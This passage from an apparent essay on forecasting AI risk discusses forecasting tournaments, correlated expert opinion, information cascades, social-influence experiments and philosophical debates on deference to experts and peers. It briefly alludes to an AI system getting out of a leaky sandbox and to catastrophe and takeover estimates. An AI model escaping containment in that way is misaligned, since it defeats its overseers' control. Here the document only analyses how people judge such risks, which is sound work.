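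This result is weak evidence that accuracy and worry are unrelated. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and forecasting the price of hydrogen well is little evidence that someone understands the risk of losing control of a machine. Most participants had also answered with some care, and a correlation is harder to detect when people differ little in skill. Still, neither side can use the tournament to claim that better forecasters agree with it.

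Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is some reason to think they underestimated the danger too. LEAP's median expert gives a global AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2 percent chance if progress is slow and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who thought rapid progress was 20 percent likely would put the overall risk at 3.6 percent. If they raised the likelihood of rapid progress to 50 percent, the risk would rise to 6 percent. That is a large increase, but much of the disagreement between specialists is about what very capable AI would do, and a new forecast of progress would not resolve it.

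Brier scores are also almost useless for comparing estimates of very unlikely events. The XPT's median forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Nobody would be alive to score these forecasts if extinction happened, and if it doesn't, they will score 0.0009 and 0.00001, a difference far too small to reward forecasters for careful thought.

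### What anyone can test before 2030

Several forecasts will be easier to judge by the end of the decade. In 2022 the XPT's superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave it 9 percent. The tournament also asked how many people in developed countries would be working or looking for work in 2030, and the actual figure will be more direct evidence for checking claims about jobs than a benchmark result.

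In LEAP, the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate. The median expert gave the same odds for 2030, and the median member of the public for 2037. If AI reaches that level soon, the superforecasters will have been the closest on this question, although they were the furthest off on AI in the XPT.

The most important forecasts will remain nearly untested. Suppose one specialist gives an AI catastrophe before 2030 a 10 percent chance, another gives it 0.1 percent, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, the observer's probability that the first specialist is right should fall only from 50 percent to 47 percent, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) is about 0.47. A catastrophe would almost completely settle the disagreement, but too late to help.

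Researchers therefore look for smaller events that would come first, such as the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months and using the results to decide how much weight to give each type of forecaster on longer-term questions. The XPT's near-zero correlations suggest that this may not help much with catastrophes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because accuracy takes so long to check and nobody knows which short-term events are good substitutes.

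### Whether untestable probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on probabilities of existential risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of millions of drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact because they understand how asteroids move. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because it has never happened and no established theory describes it. That leaves only personal judgment, and nobody can check whether anyone's judgment on this subject is good. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

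Others would use the forecasts anyway, since decisions can't wait for better ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of science against the danger of engineered pandemics, treats the XPT's forecasts as its "gold standard". It argues that these are the best forecasts anyone can feasibly produce, so people who reject them should explain why. Grace defends surveys of AI researchers in a similar way. A government that ignores a risk is also relying on an estimate of its probability, even if it never states one.

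How much the dispute matters depends on the policy. If we value each life at $1 million, a catastrophe that kills 800 million people would cost $800 trillion. A safety rule that costs $10 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.125 percent. The XPT's median superforecaster gave an AI catastrophe of that size a 2.13 percent chance by 2100 and the median expert gave it 12 percent, so both should support the rule. A long halt to AI development that costs $20 trillion and removes half of the risk would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 5 percent, so the expert should support it and the superforecaster should oppose it. No track record can show which of their forecasts is right.

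Narayanan and Kapoor could object that the assumed effects of the rule and the halt are no better supported than the probabilities. This objection is serious, but it also applies to their own recommendation, because a government can't know that a policy is worth having without some estimate of what it will do. They could also object that if a loss is large enough, even a tiny probability would justify almost any expense. That is a good reason not to set spending by multiplying a tiny, untested probability by an enormous loss.

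A legislator can still use the forecasts to check whether a decision depends on them. If a policy makes sense at both 2 and 12 percent, the legislator doesn't need to decide which is correct. If it makes sense at only one, its supporters need a better argument than a survey median.

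## Judging how much specialists copy one another

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, so people often judge such forecasts by how many specialists agree. Agreement is strong evidence when the specialists reached their conclusions separately. If 99 out of 100 specialists adopted the view of the remaining one, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than that one person's judgment.

Copying is only one reason people agree. A hundred doctors who look at the same X-ray will say the arm is broken because it is broken. Specialists can also share a mistake without speaking to one another, because they trained in the same way or read the same news. A reader can't tell from their answers alone which of these happened.

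### How many opinions a crowd is worth

The effective number of opinions is how many independent opinions a group of partly dependent ones is worth. It depends on the correlation between people's errors, *r*. If *r* is 0, one expert's mistake says nothing about anyone else's, and if *r* is 1, everyone makes the same mistake. For *n* equally accurate experts,

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

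The formula comes from the error of the group's average. When *n* experts err independently, their mistakes partly cancel, and the expected squared error of their average is 1/*n* of a single expert's. Correlated mistakes cancel less, so the fraction rises to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number is the size of the independent group whose average would be equally accurate.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as |
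|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred experts are worth about five independent ones, and asking another 900 adds almost nothing. Asking different kinds of people helps more. If 50 experts come from each of two fields, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2 within each field but none between them, those hundred experts are worth about nine independent ones.

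Nobody knows *r* for AI specialists, because calculating it requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. It may be high for questions about AI progress, since experts and superforecasters in the XPT both underestimated AI on all four tests. No one can calculate it for forecasts of human extinction.

### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that people can make the same mistake even if they all reason sensibly and have no wish to conform. This can happen in an information cascade, where people follow those before them and ignore their own evidence.

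Suppose AI researchers announce, one after another, whether they think a new safety method works. Before any testing, the method is equally likely to work or fail. Each researcher has run a private test that is right 70 percent of the time and hears the earlier verdicts, but not the test results behind them.

1. The first researcher has nothing else to go on and announces the result of her test.
2. The second researcher can work out what the first one's test showed. If his own test agrees, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he flips a coin.
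3. Suppose both have said that the method works. The third researcher now thinks there is a 75 percent chance that they are right. If her own test says the method fails, that chance drops only to 57 percent, so she also says it works.
4. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have said this whatever her test showed. He has learned nothing from her, so he is in the same position and makes the same choice. So does everyone after him.

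If the first two researchers disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. After two researchers, there is a 59.5 percent chance that a correct cascade has begun, a 19.5 percent chance that a wrong one has, and a 21 percent chance that neither has. The same odds apply to each new pair until a cascade starts. The chance that the crowd ends up right is therefore 59.5 / (59.5 + 19.5), or about 75 percent, however many researchers join.

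That is only 5 percentage points better than one researcher working alone. If 25 researchers wrote down their test results before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. Their evidence is no better than that of the people in the cascade, but the majority view reflects every researcher's result.

A prominent expert can make matters worse. In the model, if the first person to speak is even slightly more accurate than the rest, everyone else follows that person. Everyone from the third person on would do better if the first were slightly less accurate than the others, because the second would then rely on her own evidence and the rest could learn from it.

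Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one new public fact can break a cascade even after millions have joined, and even if that fact is weaker evidence than a single person's private test. In their calculations, a crowd of 1,000 people whose private tests are each right 75 percent of the time ends in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time if no public evidence appears, 86 percent if one piece appears on average, and 98 percent if ten do. If specialists' opinion swings sharply after a modest result, they may have been in a cascade, though the result may also have been more important than it looked.

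Most surveys of AI specialists ask for probabilities, rather than the yes-or-no verdicts in this model. This helps because a probability partly shows how strong a person's evidence is, which a yes-or-no verdict hides. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite another model in which people choose from a continuous range of actions and the crowd generally converges on the right answer. Giving reasons also helps, because others can then check the evidence itself.

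An open letter is much closer to the model. People decide one at a time whether to sign, they can often see who has already signed, and a signature shows almost nothing about the signer's evidence. The thousandth signature may therefore add very little evidence that the letter's claims are true.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

People can only follow the majority if they know what the majority thinks, and AI researchers have sometimes been badly wrong about that. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree. The survey ran in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the answers are dated. The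 327 respondents had each written at least two recent papers in the field and made up about 5 percent of those eligible.

The largest gaps were:

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of insights from fields such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% |
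| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |

Some of this may come from people guessing "about half" when they had no idea. Three of the four guesses are close to 50 percent, which is far off when opinion is lopsided. Guessing half could also explain why respondents seemed to judge opinion on AGI so well, since 58 percent agreed that it should be a priority.

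Other answers suggest that respondents really did misjudge one another's views. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar and meaning, but the average guess was at least 12 percentage points lower. Half also thought that most research on building explainable models was on the wrong track, but the average guess was 36 percent. Guessing "about half" would have been right both times. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of ever-larger models did not reflect what most researchers thought.

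Respondents who were more confident in their guesses were not more accurate. The few who were "completely confident" were off by 20.9 points on average, more than any other group, while those who were "slightly confident" were off by 18.5.

These results do not show that researchers copied one another, and the answers on scaling are evidence against it. Respondents thought that nearly half of their colleagues believed in scaling, yet 83 percent of respondents rejected the claim. The danger is that researchers act on mistaken beliefs about what their colleagues think. Michael and colleagues describe a young researcher who avoids an important topic because she wrongly thinks reviewers won't value it. If enough people do this, newcomers will find few papers on the topic and conclude that nobody cares about it.

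### One remark behind many forecasts

Specialists can also make correlated errors because they rely on the same source. When LEAP's panelists forecast in 2025 whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, many who gave high probabilities cited Hassabis's claim that his company was close to solving one. Panelists who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the claim or dismissed it as a corporate announcement. One expert relied instead on the Clay Institute president's statement that AI was nowhere near solving these problems.

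Suppose 30 panelists raised their forecasts because of Hassabis's remark. Their forecasts would look like 30 independent predictions of a breakthrough, but all 30 would have been wrong if he had been exaggerating. AI did solve the problem, so relying on him would have improved their forecasts of what AI could do. Copying a well-informed person can make a group more accurate, but it also makes the group depend on that person.

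The panelists who gave low forecasts also had sources in common. Many pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or that the prize rules require a two-year wait. Anyone can check those facts, but outsiders could not check how close Hassabis's company was.

LEAP also asked how much of America's electricity AI will use, and the median expert forecast for 2030 was 7 percent. Many panelists started from published projections. One quoted estimates by the Boston Consulting Group (7.5 percent by 2030) and Bloomberg (8.6 percent by 2035). Both estimates covered all data centers, but the question was only about AI, so panelists who copied them without adjusting would have agreed closely with one another and all answered too high.

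The written reasons show that outside sources influenced panelists, but they don't show that panelists influenced each other. The shared sources did not produce a consensus. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least a 50 percent chance of helping to solve a problem by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10 percent or less.

### Whether memos shaped the safety leaders' answers

In a survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, 43 of the 59 leaders who agreed to publish their answers wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power. A critic called the process an echo chamber, arguing that the organizers invited people partly because they already shared a set of views, gave them memos by prominent community members arguing for this priority, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. The critic guessed that the people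 invited represented about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

The organizers accepted that the event favored certain views and that some people had read the agenda or the memos before answering. But they highlighted particular memos only at the start. After that, attendees' votes decided which memos were most prominent, and some of the organizers' picks did poorly. The organizers thought many people had probably answered before reading any memos, though they lacked full data on this. Many attendees would also have thought about these questions long before the meeting.

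The critic makes two separate complaints. If the organizers invited like-minded people, the answers would have been similar even without the memos. If the memos changed people's minds, a more varied group might have ended up agreeing too. The published results are consistent with either explanation. To test the memos' effect, the organizers could compare people who answered before the memos were available with people who answered afterwards, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

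The complaint about invitations is better supported, because the organizers conceded part of it. One critic listed five schools of thought on AI risk, and another, who attended, thought only two or three of them were decently represented. The memos may have changed people's answers, but nobody has shown that they did. Neither complaint explains why the group still disagreed about the danger itself, with estimates ranging from 5 to 95 percent.

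### A close-knit field

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study how ideas spread among people who work on AI safety. They examine online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups, brought together by ideas such as effective altruism, have merged into one community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other.

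Their example is an undergraduate who joins a student group, reads the books it recommends, follows debates on the community's forums and takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks. In her spare time, she reads safety papers on the same forums. When she later answers a survey as an AI expert, she may know the arguments very well, but she has heard most of them from people who know one another.

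*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this study and emphasizes that the community relies on trust and reputation. It warns of a "monoculture", in which one way of thinking crowds out the rest. As a remedy, it proposes making researchers document their claims in enough detail for outsiders to challenge them.

Ahmed and colleagues identify routes by which opinions could spread, but they don't measure how much anyone's opinion changed. People who already feared AI may have sought out others who felt the same. Economists, machine learning professors and company engineers also share teachers, conferences and employers, so a similar study of any of those groups would probably find close networks too.

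More direct evidence comes from asking people whose views they rely on. In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums popular with safety researchers said whose views they relied on most about when powerful AI would arrive. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a detailed forecast, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky were among the four people named next most often. The people who ran the survey grouped their views with Cotra's because the three depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Someone who consulted all three would therefore have had fewer than three independent opinions.

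This is evidence of influence, but only among volunteers on two websites. These respondents may have understated how much others influenced them, because their community is more impressed by people who work out their own views. They relied on surveys of AI researchers less than one of the organizers had expected.

### What it costs to disagree

Cotra's readers followed her because they thought she knew more than they did. People may also go along with a group because they feel uncomfortable opposing it. *A normative theory of luck* calls the first informational influence and the second normative influence. Normative influence can make opinion look more uniform than it is without changing what people privately believe.

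Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks have faced suspicion from other academics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that one of those academics, Naomi Saphra, made a comparison with religion, but that universities are becoming more accepting of safety research. Safety researchers responded partly by building their own institutions, which freed them from some of academia's burdens but may also have cut them off from useful criticism.

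People in the safety community face pressure too. When people from an AI forecasting organization announced a start-up, a forum commenter urged such organizations to hire more carefully. The commenter wanted them to employ people with varied opinions to counter bias, but thought that anyone who used what they learned there to profit from speeding up AI would badly damage trust. A young researcher who is optimistic about AI could read that exchange and decide to keep quiet about that optimism in job interviews.

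Critics of mainstream research may also be less willing to speak in public. In the 2022 survey, 67 percent of respondents thought that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents had guessed. Michael and colleagues suggest that this reluctance may explain the gap, or that others had wrongly dismissed the critics as a small minority.

These accounts make it plausible that some people on each side hide their views, but they don't show how many. The anonymous signatures on the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that worried employees of AI companies felt some pressure too. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem because respondents don't have to defend their answers to colleagues.

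### When seeing other people's answers does harm

To measure influence properly, researchers have to control which opinions each person sees. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, did this with 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students estimated quantities such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for being close to the truth, so they gained nothing from agreeing with others. Between rounds, they saw everyone's estimates, only the average, or nothing.

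When students saw other people's estimates, their own became much more similar and they grew more confident, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range, where someone relying on the group for advice would be less likely to look for it.

For example, suppose the right answer is 100, and two people say 80 and 140. Their average is 110, and the truth lies between their answers. After seeing each other's answers, they say 105 and 115. Each is now closer to the truth and may well feel more certain. But the truth now lies outside their range, and their average is still 110, so anyone who uses the average is no better off.

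The experiment was a harsher test than it looks because the students who saw only the average saw the ordinary mean, which a few enormous guesses had pushed far too high. For example, Switzerland had 184 people per square kilometer, but the mean of the first estimates was 2,644, even though half of the students had guessed 130 or less. A better summary, such as the median, might have helped them more.

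*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) describes the result as surprising, because earlier research had found that people made better estimates after seeing group statistics or other people's arguments. Saeri and colleagues studied 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, which relies on the same kind of feedback, so their specialists' final ratings were not independent.

### When it helps

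Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, where everyone had the same number of contacts; a centralized network, where a few people had far more influence than the rest; or a control group that saw nobody else's answers. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, and those in the networks could revise their estimates after seeing their contacts' answers.

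In the decentralized networks, the average estimate became more accurate because people who started close to the truth tended to change their answers less. Suppose the right answer is 100. One person says 100 and stays there, while another says 160 and moves to 130. Their average improves from 130 to 115. If both had moved equally far toward each other, the average would have stayed at 130.

Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* summarizes the other half of the experiment as showing that centralized networks made groups less accurate. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) is more precise. It reports that a centralized group's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the few people at its center, so the group can still do well if they happen to be right.

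Becker's result does not fully explain why the Zurich students failed to improve, since they all had equal access to one another's answers. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that the effect of centralization also depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. The same network can therefore improve one group's answer and worsen another's.

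The debate about AI looks more like a centralized network. Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and a few others reach millions of people, including most specialists, but very few specialists reach them. This comparison is informal, because nobody has mapped who influences whom across the field. If it is right, the accuracy of specialist opinion depends heavily on a small number of people.

It is also unclear whether the most accurate AI specialists are the least willing to change their minds. Professional calorie counters may know that they are good at it, but nobody has practiced predicting the effects of superintelligence. Specialists may hold to a view because they have strong evidence or because they are publicly known for it. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's resistance to influence to find better estimates. That could work for questions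 with known answers, but for AI risk it might favor the stubborn. In the XPT, neither side changed its views much in four months, though at least one must have been badly wrong.

### When news travels too fast

Copying affects what scientists investigate as well as what they say. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, scientists choose between an established method and a new one that may be better. They use whichever looks better, see their own results and those of their contacts, and update their beliefs. If everyone sees every result, the community agrees quickly but is more likely to abandon the better method after a few unlucky results. With fewer connections, the community learns more slowly but is right more often.

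Suppose an old treatment cures 50 percent of patients and a new one cures 60 percent. A doctor tries the new treatment on five people, and two or fewer recover, which happens 32 percent of the time. If every other doctor hears about this and gives up on the new treatment, nobody will discover that it was better. If seven doctors don't hear about it and run their own trials with five patients each, the chance that all seven also see two or fewer recoveries is about 3 in 10,000.

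Zollman later applied the idea to stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for their discovery. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that limiting communication helps only when a problem is hard, for instance when the two methods are nearly equal or each study is small.

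AI safety probably contains many hard problems of this kind, because researchers often can't tell from a few experiments whether a method will work on much more capable systems. A field can therefore benefit from people who keep working on an unpopular idea. LeCun's alternative to language models may prove useful to AI research even if he is wrong about their limits. That is not a reason for a legislator to give his forecasts extra weight, because a stubborn researcher can help a field and still forecast poorly.

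### How to look for copying

A reader can start by tracing the reasons specialists give. If twelve specialists cite the same executive, report or experiment, that source counts as one piece of evidence, and it matters whether any of them checked it. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached the same conclusion by different methods, such as testing models, studying past technologies and analyzing company data.

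The next step is to ask people for their independent impressions, meaning what they would believe before adjusting for what others think. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends asking people how they arrived at their dates. In one of its sample answers, someone adopts Cotra's date because she seems to have thought about it most. A journalist who heard only the date might count that person as a second expert who agrees with her.

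Some researchers already try to separate independent judgment from deference. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others. In *Broad timelines*, a forecaster says the probabilities they state are usually closer to their own view than to one adjusted for other people's opinions, "to avoid deference cascades". The forecaster admits that the two are hard to separate, because their own view comes from talking to many people.

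The order of events can also help. The evidence may have persuaded specialists separately if their opinions changed after a new result that each could examine, but copying is more likely if the change followed a famous scientist's interview. When both happen within a few months, as in 2023, the order can't show which one changed people's minds. If a group has discussed a question, the answers its members gave beforehand are useful too. If those answers varied widely and then converged, and nobody can say which new fact or argument caused the change, the later agreement adds little evidence.

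Survey teams could test for copying directly. Before asking about the risk of extinction, they could tell a random half of respondents that the median answer in an earlier survey was 5 percent. If that half gave answers closer to 5 percent than the others did, the difference would show how much the figure had influenced them. The test would probably understate the total influence, because many respondents in both halves would already have seen the figure in a headline.

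## Deciding how far to defer

After tracing repeated opinions back to their sources, a reader may find that only a few specialists have thought hard about a question, and those few may contradict one another. The reader can trust one specialist, judge the arguments independently, or do some of each. Deference means adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without weighing the evidence oneself. Everybody defers to experts about bridges and medicines. AI is a harder case because the specialists disagree so much and nobody can yet check their most important claims.

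### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether someone who knows little about a subject can have good reasons for trusting one expert over another. Novices can't compare the experts' answers with their own, because they have no opinion on the subject or don't trust the one they have. A juror choosing between two eyewitnesses has a similar problem, but can find out whether each was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman looked for equivalent checks on experts and listed five kinds of evidence.

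The first is the experts' arguments. Goldman calls many of their statements esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, which suggests that the first knows the subject better. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show practice at debating. This check works fairly well for AI because much of the argument is public, but it fails when specialists don't address each other's points. LeCun, for example, blames the Hugging Face attack on a leaky sandbox. To compare him with Bengio, a journalist would have to ask both men whether a better sandbox would also contain a much more capable system.

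The second is how many other experts agree. Suppose an expert endorses 80 percent of the safety methods that work and 40 percent of those that don't. A novice who starts at even odds should become 67 percent confident in a method when this expert endorses it. If a second expert of the same quality runs a separate test and agrees, the novice's confidence should rise to 80 percent. But the second opinion counts only if its holder might have caught the first expert's mistake. If it comes from a follower who repeats nine in ten of the first expert's endorsements, whether they are right or wrong, the novice's confidence should stay at 67 percent.

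Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers could add evidence by choosing well whom to follow. If ten engineers have each worked with several forecasters and all now rely on the same one, their choice is some evidence that she is good, even though they copy her forecasts. Followers who picked her because she is famous add much less evidence.

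Credentials and other experts' ratings come third. Goldman treats them as a further form of agreement, because examiners pass students who have learned what the examiners believe. They do little to settle the main disputes about AI, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award but disagree about the risks.

The fourth is evidence of interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of cancer drug studies, in which 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, a novice can easily find out who owns shares in what, but both sides often have something to gain. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because the other experts a novice consults will have it too.

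He thinks the last kind, track records, may be the best. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. A novice can therefore confirm that someone knew things before other people could. Novices can check AI predictions about benchmark scores and revenue this way, but not predictions about catastrophes.

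*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether such methods reliably lead novices to better-justified judgments. For AI, the methods seem more useful for ruling people out than for deciding which expert to believe. A reader can use them to dismiss a columnist who has never answered an objection, but Bengio and LeCun would both pass most of the tests.

### Experts outside their own field

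In 2019 the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gave the name "epistemic trespassing" to the common habit of experts in one field passing judgment in another where they lack competence. Trespassers are easy to mistake for experts in the second field because they are experts in the first. They can also fool themselves, since they know too little about the second field to notice what they are missing. A good example is Hinton's 2016 advice about radiologists, which overlooked the work they do besides reading scans.

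It would be a mistake to ignore every expert who comments outside their own field, because the largest questions about AI span several fields. An estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on machine learning, computer security, economics and politics, and nobody is an expert in all four. A reader can split such an estimate into parts and give a specialist's opinion the most weight on the part that matches their work.

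### When equals disagree

Experts also have to decide how far to defer to one another. Kelly (2006) calls people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally intelligent, honest and thorough, and equally familiar with the evidence and arguments. Two safety researchers who have read the same papers and still disagree might be peers.

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2007 that people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. If two friends with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race and name different winners, each should think it equally likely that the other is right. Suppose one of them instead decided, after every such disagreement, that she was 70 percent likely to be right. After 100 disagreements, she would conclude that she had been right about 70 times and her friend about 30, and so that she was the better judge. Elga calls it absurd to reach that conclusion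 without checking a single result.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that this "equal weight view" neglects the evidence. Suppose two peers study the same data, and one gives a hypothesis an 80 percent chance while the other gives it 20, which is what the data support. If both move to 50, the person who read the data correctly has to move as far as the one who misread them. Two peers can also make the same mistake. If the data support 30 percent and they start at 70 and 90, they will settle on 80, which is reasonable on the equal weight view.

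His alternative, the "total evidence view", counts both the original evidence and the fact that peers read it differently. A mathematician with a valid proof should become less sure of it if every colleague independently rejects it, even though they are all wrong. But if two friends split a restaurant bill and one says that each person owes $450, more than the whole bill, the other can dismiss that answer. As more independent peers weigh in, their opinions count for more relative to the original evidence, so with enough of them the two views lead to nearly the same conclusion.

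The trouble with Kelly's view is that people who misread evidence usually feel as confident as people who read it well. He accepts this, which is why he gives peers' opinions some weight. But he offers no formula for how much, so two stubborn people could each cite him in their own defense. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* addresses his challenge but still concludes that something close to equal weight must be right.

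Neither view supports a simple rule for AI risk. There is little direct evidence about systems far more capable than people, so on the total evidence view specialists' opinions should be relatively important. But Kelly also warns that agreement among many people is weak evidence unless they formed their opinions independently. He quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly everyone of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction about language, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it, and who could not believe this was an accident. Counting the safety researchers or machine learning professors who hold a view could mislead in the same way.

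### Disputes over who is a peer

If people had to meet every peer halfway, it seems that nobody could hold a firm opinion on anything controversial. Elga answers that opponents in such disputes are rarely peers. A peer is someone you would have thought as likely to be right as you are, before you considered the disputed question. A skeptic about AI catastrophe may already believe that the worried side is wrong about how fast companies adopt technology, how easily machines acquire goals and how well governments react to danger. She therefore expects them to be wrong about catastrophe too, and they can reason the same way about her, so the equal weight view doesn't tell either side to meet the other halfway.

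This may be why the opposing groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration hardly changed their views after dozens of hours of discussion. It also shows a weakness in the equal weight view, because people who count only those who share their other beliefs as peers will mostly defer to people who already agree with them. Elga replies that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments, and that people often disagree with their own camp. On the total evidence view, a person who misreads the evidence and therefore dismisses critics is unreasonable, even if the dismissal fits their other beliefs.

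People also discount their critics by calling them biased. According to a review in The Philosopher, Ballantyne argues that we often lack good grounds for this, since we may see bias in others because we fail to see our own. Anyone who dismisses a specialist should be able to name a related question on which that specialist was wrong and explain how they know. It would be a good reason, for example, that the specialist expected no model to pass a particular test before 2030 and one passed it in 2025. Saying that the specialist is wrong about nearly everything to do with AI isn't a good reason, because it only repeats the disagreement.

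The equal weight view has a further problem when people disagree about the view itself. Kelly rejects it, so if Elga follows the view and regards Kelly as a peer, it seems he should become less confident in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that a rule with no exceptions would produce incoherent advice. He recommends moving toward a peer's opinion on many subjects, but not on how to handle disagreement.

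### The case for modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) draws practical advice from this debate, especially for effective altruists. Lewis argued that in most cases people should "pay scarcely any attention" to the view they find most persuasive and adopt an idealized consensus of experts instead. He reasoned that your own view is one person's reading of the evidence and deserves no extra weight because it is yours.

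Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to popularize the idea that AI could kill everyone, attacked what he called "modest epistemology" in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017. He thought people should ask whether anyone in a system gains by getting the answer right. Stock prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can profit from it. But Yudkowsky believed Japan's central bank had kept money too tight for years, though its governors knew far more economics than he did. They didn't get richer if Japan did, and no outsider could profit much by correcting them. The bank later loosened its policy, and he counted the growth that followed as support for his view.

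Lewis and Yudkowsky were not exactly answering each other. When Lewis posted his essay on another forum under the name Thrasymachus, a reader warned that Yudkowsky was criticizing more than the strong version of modesty it defended. Yudkowsky's test also has a gap, because a system that doesn't reward right answers gives outsiders no feedback either. Specialists don't get rich by correctly estimating the chance of human extinction, which is a reason to doubt their estimates, but an amateur's estimate is no better tested.

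Lewis's advice works best where experts largely agree, as they do about vaccines. On AI, a reader first has to decide which group's consensus to adopt. Published AI researchers, superforecasters and safety leaders gave very different estimates of the risk of extinction or similar outcomes, even allowing for differences in the questions they were asked. To choose between these groups, even a modest reader has to judge whether the subject is mainly about machine learning, forecasting or safety research, and that judgment affects the answer they reach.

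### Deferring to one prominent person

Yudkowsky is himself one of the people others defer to most. In 2022 he was publicly saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that readers should give this estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject. He gave several examples of dramatic predictions that had failed or looked overconfident:

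- In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity unless superintelligence came first.
- In 2001 he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008 he described a small group building such an AI in a basement with little computing power. He thought it could plausibly raise economic output by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week.

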